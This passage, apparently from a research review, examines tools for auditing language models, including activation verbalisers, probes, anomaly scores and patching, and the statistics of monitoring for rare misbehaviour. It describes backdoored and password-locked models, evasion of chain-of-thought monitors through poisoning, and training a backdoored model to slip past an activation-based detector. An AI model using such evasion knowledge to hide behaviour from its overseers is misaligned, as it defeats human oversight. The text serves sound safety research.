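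Checking a grader by hand can't easily establish an error rate this low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their grader with human judgement on 186 readings. Even if all 186 had been innocent and the grader had flagged none, the upper 95 percent limit on its true error rate would still have been about 1.6 percent (the limit is roughly $3/n$ when there are no errors in $n$ cases). At that rate, more than half of all innocent transcripts would set off the alarm.

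The rarity of real cases makes the problem worse. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains the behaviour the auditor is looking for, and the detector catches 95 percent of real cases with false alarms on 4 percent of the others. In a million transcripts there are 100 real cases, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 39,996 innocent transcripts. The chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.04}\approx0.0024$$

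or 0.24 percent, about one alarm in 420.

The same detector would look excellent in a typical research paper. On a test set with equal numbers of real and innocent cases, 96 percent of its alarms would be right. Its AUC would be about 0.99 if the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width. AUC doesn't reflect the problem because it doesn't depend on how rare real cases are. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection that uses AUC as its main measure, acknowledges that detectors in real use need strict limits on false alarms and leaves those to future work.

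Denamganaï suggests reporting results at a threshold that gives 1 percent false alarms on control data. That would be an improvement, but with one real case in 10,000 and the same hit rate, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500. To show that a detector was this reliable, an auditor would have to run it on more than 30,000 innocent transcripts without getting any alarms. At 50 readings per transcript and 500 tokens per reading, an NLA would have to generate more than 750 million tokens for this check alone.

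The detector is still useful. It narrows a million transcripts down to about 40,000 that contain 95 percent of the real cases, and a slower check could then examine those. Its alarms are also much more reliable where misconduct is common. If one transcript in ten contained real misconduct, about 73 percent of alarms would be correct. In routine monitoring, however, an alarm is a reason to look more closely but is very poor evidence of misconduct by itself.

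### What a calibrated score would need

A score is calibrated if it can be taken as a probability, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's awareness score is not calibrated, because it depends on how many readings are taken per transcript. Suppose each reading has a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged. With 10 readings per transcript, 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware. With the same model, this would rise to 22 percent with 50 readings and 63 percent with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule for combining readings arbitrary, which is one reason they treat the score as relative.

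Calibration requires cases where the right answer is known. In the secret-word test, Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled words to tune the best method for free-text answers. That method samples 20 answers and uses their agreement as the confidence. For a model hiding the word "blue", it assigned 75 percent confidence to a right answer and 10 percent to a wrong one. But confidence tuned on a test where every model has a secret will be too high in a population where hardly any do.

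Nobody has labels for whether an ordinary model believed it was being evaluated. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create some. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents about fictional models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for each answer.

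The group tried to predict the symbol from activations taken before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 scores based on the probability the Jacobian lens assigned to lists of words about evaluation or deployment, and an activation oracle that had to choose between evaluation and deployment. They gave the oracle the options in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. None of these methods consistently beat chance.

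This result is discouraging, but the label is imperfect. Without a system prompt, the symbol appeared in 91 percent of answers to MMLU questions and 8 percent of answers in ordinary conversations, but never on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that tests a model's safety. The model may have learned mostly to mark exam questions. But the rate on HarmBench rose to 94 percent when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation, so the symbol's use depends on more than the question format. The group did not test an NLA.

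### A detector that uses no words

An auditor can also get an anomaly signal without translating activations into text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a reference model that they train to imitate it. The reference starts as a public model that they assume to be clean. They train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations:

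$$\min_\theta\;\operatorname*{mean}_x\;\sum_\ell\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x;\theta)-h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\ell$ a layer and $\theta$ the reference's weights. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger of a hidden behaviour, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation only. On a new prompt, the anomaly score is the remaining disagreement at the last token:

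$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The auditor needs the clean starting model and a pool of prompts to test, but she doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour. Neither model has to write anything. The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any hidden behaviour, although the researchers specified a few groups close to a trigger.

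The next table shows how many standard deviations each score lies above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour. If the scores of harmless prompts followed a bell curve, 5 percent of them would be above 1.645.

| Suspect and trigger | With the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
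| Political slant when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Hostile output after a fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety rules after a memorised string | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Answers multiple-choice questions well only with a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek base model, topics politically sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Detection was strong for every planted behaviour tested and weak for censorship, especially in DeepSeek's model. The high scores for near misses are useful here, though they would normally count as false alarms. The pool contained no prompts with the exact Harry Potter trigger, but a group about Harry Potter scored about 6 and another about obsession with a fictional franchise scored about 3. An auditor who looked at both could guess the trigger.

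The score measures any difference between the two models, including harmless ones. Two models that separate companies have trained to refuse harmful requests will still disagree on such requests. The score also depends on the starting model. When the group audited two Qwen models with a Llama model as the starting point, the scores on prompts with the trigger fell from about 8 and 10 to between 3 and 4. All the suspect models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method works on frontier models.

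Hiding a behaviour from the detector seems difficult, though the researchers tested this on only one behaviour. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. With the strongest penalty for diverging, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th of 518, but the model then showed the hidden behaviour in only 13 percent of the cases where it should have.

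The method fails to locate meaningless triggers. The score of 95.1 for the memorised string comes from prompts that already contained it, which an auditor wouldn't have. In the ordinary pool, she would see requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives ranked near the top, and could conclude that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. For the model with the password, multiple-choice questions stood out by more than 12 standard deviations, which points to the affected task but not to the password. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such triggers from ordinary prompts. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so testing similar prompts wouldn't bring the auditor closer to it.

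## Why a warning need not identify the trigger or the mechanism

A reading describes a single activation, but the trigger of a behaviour may lie far back in the text, and the mechanism spans many tokens and layers. A reading can therefore describe its activation correctly and still leave out both. For example, just before the model answers the planet question with (D), the activation might encode only that the model is choosing Mercury and that Mercury fits the astronomy badly. A perfect verbaliser's reading would then warn the overseer without mentioning the black square.

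*Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (Severi, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning that did not identify the trigger or the target. Readings marked a coming answer as odd just before it appeared.

### The trigger can be at another token or layer

By the time a model answers, it may have turned "there is a square beside Mercury" into "choose Mercury". It needs only the conclusion to write the answer, so the later activations may no longer contain the square. The overseer could instead read the activation at the square itself. But a transformer processes text from left to right, so that activation was complete before the model wrote its answer. It can contain the square, and perhaps a plan to follow it, but it can't show whether the model did.

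*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-27B, asked to write a short script introduction for the tabloid title "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", invented a story about the actor's secret gifts to charity. When the researchers changed "Crew" to "Fans", the charity story disappeared. Yet the NLA's reading at "Crew" was about a 1960s television show and mentioned neither giving nor anyone who might receive something. Other readings did describe the charity. An auditor would have had descriptions of the word and the behaviour, but nothing to connect them. The NLA covers only one layer, so a reading from another layer might have shown the connection.

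### The verbaliser can have the information and not report it

Some triggers have no ordinary name. In one small backdoor, the trigger was a three-digit code, and none of the passages that activation inversion generated for it contained the code. Verbalisers can also fail on common words.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes an experiment with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. The researchers trained activation oracles on top of these versions, as an auditor who suspected a particular model might do, and compared them with oracles trained on the original model or on a version that hid a different word. For all five words, an oracle trained on the model that hid the word became worse at naming it but could still name other hidden words. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on the leaf model missed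 "leaf" but not "moon".

A linear probe could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the word had reached the oracle. The logit lens showed the word's rank falling from the middle layers onwards, most sharply near the output. When the researchers removed the trained changes from the oracle's middle layers, it regained some ability to name the word. Training on the word-hiding model had apparently carried over the tendency not to write the word. The oracles that failed were usually confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor could not have relied on low confidence to spot the failures.

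The obvious remedy is to train the oracle on an earlier, unmodified model, as Karvonen and colleagues did in *Activation Oracles*. That requires an earlier model without the hidden behaviour. But in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, starting the NLA from the audited model may have helped. It is still unclear which model to start from, because the evidence for the blind spots comes from planted words in one small model, and the researchers did not test NLAs.

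### Readings that contain an influence but not its effect

A reading can describe an influence without showing whether it changed the model's answer. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, asked two small models, a Qwen and a Gemma, the same survey questions with and without pressure towards one option. The pressure was a short biography of someone who preferred option (C), a statement that most people had chosen (C), or four solved examples whose answers were all the same letter. A trial counted as swayed if the pressure changed the model's answer to the favoured option.

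Sood then took the activation at the last token of the pressured prompt, before the model had written anything, and used a released NLA to write a reading of it. A simple classifier tried to recover three facts about the trial from the words of the reading, on questions it had not seen in training. It recovered the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98. Its AUC for the direction of the pressure was 0.81 and 0.92 in the two cases with enough data to measure it. Its AUC for whether the pressure had changed the answer was only 0.58 to 0.60.

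Even that small signal may come from the answer. If a model chooses the option that the pressure favoured, it is more likely to have been swayed than if it chooses another one. Sood therefore ran the classifier on the answer alone, and also trained a linear probe on the activation:

| Evidence used to predict a swayed answer | Biography | "Most people chose" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
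| Reading | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| Linear probe on the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

The readings were no better than the answer alone. The probe did much better for the statement about most people, and a probe using only one number from the activation still reached 0.765. So the activation given to the NLA contained useful information that was missing from its readings. For the biography, the probe's advantage was small, and the single-number probe did no better than chance.

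A probe could score well by measuring only how undecided the model was, because a model with no firm view on a question is probably easier to sway. A good score therefore doesn't show that the probe found a record of what the model would otherwise have answered. Knowing that the model was undecided would still be useful to an auditor, but it is weaker information than knowing that answer.

The readings predicted swayed answers far better on an older collection of questions in which a user first stated an opinion, with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. Sood attributes this to easier data. The collection has only 32 distinct claims, many trials share their wording, and the pressure swayed the answer in 47 percent of trials, compared with 6 to 23 percent for the survey questions.

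### Whether training rewards naming the cause

Sood suspected that the NLA leaves out the effect because mentioning it doesn't improve the reconstruction. To test this, Sood took 200 readings for each model and added a sentence stating either that the user's opinion had moved the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. If mentioning the effect helped, the true sentence should have brought the reconstructed vector closer to the original than the false one did. The two sentences did not differ reliably, and both gave worse reconstructions than an unrelated sentence of similar length.

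This fits the explanation, but the 200 readings came from the older collection, where the readings already predicted swayed answers well. The added sentence may have repeated what the reconstructor could get from the rest of the text. The reconstructor may also not have been trained on such sentences. Sood's conclusion that no prompt could recover the link from an NLA trained this way is therefore too strong. A better test, which Sood proposes as future work, would reward the NLA during training for reporting the link.

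### Several causes can produce the same state

Suppose the overseer gets this reading just before the answer to the planet question: "The chosen option does not follow from the astronomy." She considers four explanations. The model may have made an ordinary mistake, followed a mark beside the option, memorised a wrong answer during training, or followed a suggestion from the user. With invented numbers, Bayes' rule gives:

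| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this reading | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Mark beside the option | 12% | 80% | 48% |
| Memorised wrong answer | 6% | 80% | 24% |
| User's suggestion | 2% | 80% | 8% |

To get the last column, she multiplies the two numbers in each row and divides by the sum of all four products, which is 0.20. As a warning, the reading is excellent. It raises the probability that something other than an ordinary mistake is responsible from 20 to 80 percent. But the odds among the three unusual causes were 6 to 3 to 1 before the reading, and they are still 6 to 3 to 1 afterwards. For any two causes $C_i$ and $C_j$ and a reading $z$,

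$$\frac{P(C_i\mid z)}{P(C_j\mid z)}=\frac{P(z\mid C_i)}{P(z\mid C_j)}\cdot\frac{P(C_i)}{P(C_j)}$$

When both causes make the reading equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. If the overseer then reports that the mark was responsible, she is relying entirely on what she believed before the reading. Ten more such readings would not change the odds either.

Erasing the square would help show whether it caused the changed answer. Suppose the answer then returns to Jupiter, which has a 95 percent chance of happening if the square was the cause and a 5 percent chance under each of the other explanations. The probability that the square was the cause rises from 48 to about 95 percent.

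A reading can also distinguish between the causes if its wording depends on them. For example, if a verbaliser wrote "marked option" much more often when a mark had caused the answer, that phrase would be evidence that a mark was the cause.

### What would have happened without the trigger

Saying that the square caused the answer implies that the model would have answered differently in a run without the square. An activation comes from only one of these two runs. It may contain clues about the other, such as a competing answer that the model nearly chose, but it doesn't have to.

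Bazzani and Mossing tested this directly with their misleading black squares. Qwen3-8B answered each question five times with the square and five times without it, and they dropped questions where fewer than four of the five answers agreed. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked wrong option with the square and the right option without it, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer both times. The judge had to tell the two groups apart from a reading at the last square, and was also given 48 other readings labelled with the correct verdicts.

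Bazzani and Mossing suspect that longer training and new designs did not help on this test because activations contain little about the run without the square. Sood's probe gives some reason to doubt this, since it found information about swayed answers that the readings had left out. The judge may also be part of the problem. Sood added a made-up marker word only to readings from swayed trials, then asked a judge model to pick the swayed reading from each pair. The judge was right 43 percent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 percent for Gemma, although noticing the word would have given a perfect score. Bazzani and Mossing's judge learned from labelled examples, so it may have done better. Training a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations at the last square would help settle whether they contain this information.

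### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

Karvonen and Ong's group ran a much broader test with behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent looked through a model's responses to real user prompts for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find out what was responsible. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

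The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading parameter names `max` and `min` were the trigger, since the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought them worth testing. Another model then received the transcript and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.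 The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and changing the number of tool calls or tokens made no difference. The researchers also had another Claude model work overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but it didn't succeed.

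The readings nearly always contained both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a link between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge look for explicit statements that one caused the other, and it found them for 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6 percent. When the judge examined readings from every token in the transcript instead of only those the predictor had chosen, the rate rose only to 1.2 percent, so better token selection would not have solved the problem.

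Weaker hints were common. A judge blinded to which claims were true found a supporting hint in the readings for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so a hint would raise a 50 percent chance that a claim is true to about 61 percent. This overstates the hints' value, because most of them repeated what the transcript already contained. Adding them to the transcript-based prediction increased the AUC by 0.001.

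The lack of a stated cause could also mislead the predictor. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 was more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had one. In the "Crew" example, it treated the uninformative reading as evidence that the word was unimportant and lowered its estimate from 34 to 20 percent.

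Individual readings sometimes helped. Gemma had explained an odd expression in some decompiled code, `*&a5`, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Without the NLA, the predictor attributed this mistake to the surrounding code. The readings repeated the same phrase about optimisation and never mentioned decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor then raised its estimate that the mistake would persist without the surrounding code from 25 to 72 percent, and the mistake did persist.

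In another case, the readings misled the predictor. Gemma had filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. xQc is also a famous streamer, so the readings contained a lot about famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not matter.

### Why planted secrets are easier to find

These results seem to conflict with the audits in which verbalisers recovered secret words or a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the cause is in the prompt. A secret word trained into a model is absent from the prompt, so it stands out in a reading. When an ordinary model misreads `max` and `min`, the cause is already in the prompt, so the auditor has no reason to single out those names when they appear in a reading.

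The test covers mostly simple behaviours, and only those with a cause that a clean edit could reveal. The researchers also did not let the predictor edit prompts or change activations, since either would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. In a summary for Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues add that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations.

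They also note that safety reports mostly use readings to make claims about what a model believed, not what it would have done. But such claims often depend on a comparison with another run. For example, a reading that indicates a model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it considered the bypass forbidden. They therefore treat causal claims based on readings as suggestive, and recommend testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

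### A signal that predicts errors but does not repair them

An internal signal can also predict a failure without identifying its mechanism. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model's written solution to a maths problem would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, they trained the probe on 100 problems and tested it on 200 others. The probe had an AUC of 0.953 when applied to the activation at the end of the solution, compared with 0.674 for the model's own stated confidence. On a five-point scale, that confidence averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

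The signal was already present in the first reasoning step, where a probe on that step alone had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the step's words. The group concludes that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them in its text.

The early figure is uncertain because it comes from 89 problems, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.634 to 0.840. The text classifier uses word frequencies and can't follow an argument, so a capable language model might have found more in the same step. The signal might also partly reflect how hard the problem is, so "concealment" may be too strong a word.

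To check whether the error score only reflected a problem's difficulty, Yuan and colleagues had the models solve the same problems several times and compared right and wrong attempts at each one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the score averaged 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so difficulty can't fully explain it. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong attempts.

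The group then tried to use the signal to correct the errors. They first steered two Qwen models away from the probe's error direction while the models wrote their solutions:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. At $\alpha=1$, the formula removes the part of the activation along the error direction. At $\alpha=8$, it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. The biggest gain was four percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter model at $\alpha=8$, but the 3-billion-parameter model lost six points at the same setting.

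In the next experiment, the 3B model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the probe picked the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a random choice and 75 percent for a majority vote. For 88 percent of the problems, at least one of the 12 solutions was correct.

Asking the models to revise their work did not help either. Accuracy fell by three points when they revised every solution, and rose by just one point even when they revised only solutions known to be wrong.

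In the last experiment, activation patching, the researchers copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. When they blended the two in equal parts, accuracy fell from 65 to zero percent in the 3B model and from 33 to 7 percent in the 7B model. Subtracting the error direction on these problems did not help the 3B model at the milder setting, but it raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. This is an exception to the paper's claim that every intervention failed, though probably a minor one. All the 7B figures fit a test with 15 problems, so the rise would be only two more correct answers.

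Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which measures a fever but can't cure it, and call it "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments support only the narrower claim that these attempts to use the signal did not reliably repair the errors. Choosing among finished solutions and asking for a revision don't change the signal inside the model, so they can't show whether it has a causal role. Patching does change it, but the patched activations come from a different solution with different words at each step, so they may disrupt the new attempt even if they contain something the model needs.

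A high error score after the first step gives an auditor a reason to distrust the answer, but it doesn't show which later step will go wrong or what to change. If a verbaliser put the signal into words, perhaps as "this solution is likely to fail", she would know no more about the cause.

### Following a warning to its cause

Investigators have found causes by following up on readings. Anthropic traced readings about the user's native language to faulty translations in its training data, and readings about reward models helped an auditing agent find a hidden objective.

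Karvonen and colleagues question how much the readings contributed to cases like the first. They took four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause. Each model proposed five explanations in each of ten attempts. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six attempts. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 listed the faulty translations first nine times and Opus 4.5 did so three times.

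The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have helped the models guess, but the result still weakens the claim that readings reveal causes nobody would have thought of. The hidden-objective audit is better evidence for the readings, because agents with neither an NLA nor the training data rarely succeeded. Readings are also useful for scanning many transcripts for something odd, before anyone has noticed a behaviour to explain.

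Once there is a list of possible causes, the most direct way to find a trigger is to edit the prompt. Karvonen's group ran 5 to 15 experiments per behaviour, for about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. But some causes, such as a suspicion of being tested, are hard to isolate this way.

Patching adds information about where a known trigger takes effect. The overseer runs the planet question twice, once with the black square and once with a harmless character in its place, so that the tokens line up. She then copies one activation from the clean run into the marked run and measures how much of the original answer comes back:

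$$\text{recovery}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{marked}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{marked}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability the model gives to Jupiter. Suppose it is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the marked one. If patching the square's token at layer 10 raises it to 0.82, the recovery is $0.72/0.80$, or 90 percent. If patching the same token at layer 30 raises it only to 0.14, the recovery is 5 percent, so the square's influence must have moved to other tokens between those layers. That movement is part of the mechanism, and no single reading could have shown it. The method requires two closely matched runs, so it is of little use until she has a good idea of the trigger.

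An attribution graph can show a whole route at once. Its nodes are the features active at each token, and its connections estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. A simple estimate multiplies a feature's activity by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in that activity. If a feature for "marked option" has an activity of 2 and the gradient of Mercury's score is 0.6, the feature contributes about 1.2 to that score. For the tool that returned 492, such a graph indicated that the model had relied mainly on its own earlier result.

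The overseer can follow the graph's connections back from the answer to the input, which may lead her to a trigger she had not considered. But the contributions are estimates that hold best for small changes, and the graph can't include a concept for which the dictionary has no feature. She should therefore confirm an important connection by suppressing the feature and running the model again.

Steering tests whether a concept in a reading can influence behaviour. Subtracting the "marked option" direction from the marked question comes closer to testing what happened in the original run than adding it to an unmarked question. Either way, the overseer should also try unrelated directions of the same size, because vectors from the wrong problem corrected almost as many of Gemma's maths answers as vectors from the right one. If steering has no effect, the concept may still have mattered at a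 layer or token she did not steer.

Searching the training data can explain why the model has the behaviour. Patching might have shown how Opus 4.6 came to reply in Russian, but only the faulty translations in its training data suggest why it learned to, and a developer can fix those. A reading can give the search a starting point, such as "native language" or "reward model biases". But companies rarely publish their training data, even when they release a model's weights, so outside auditors may find the trigger and much of the mechanism without learning where the behaviour came from.
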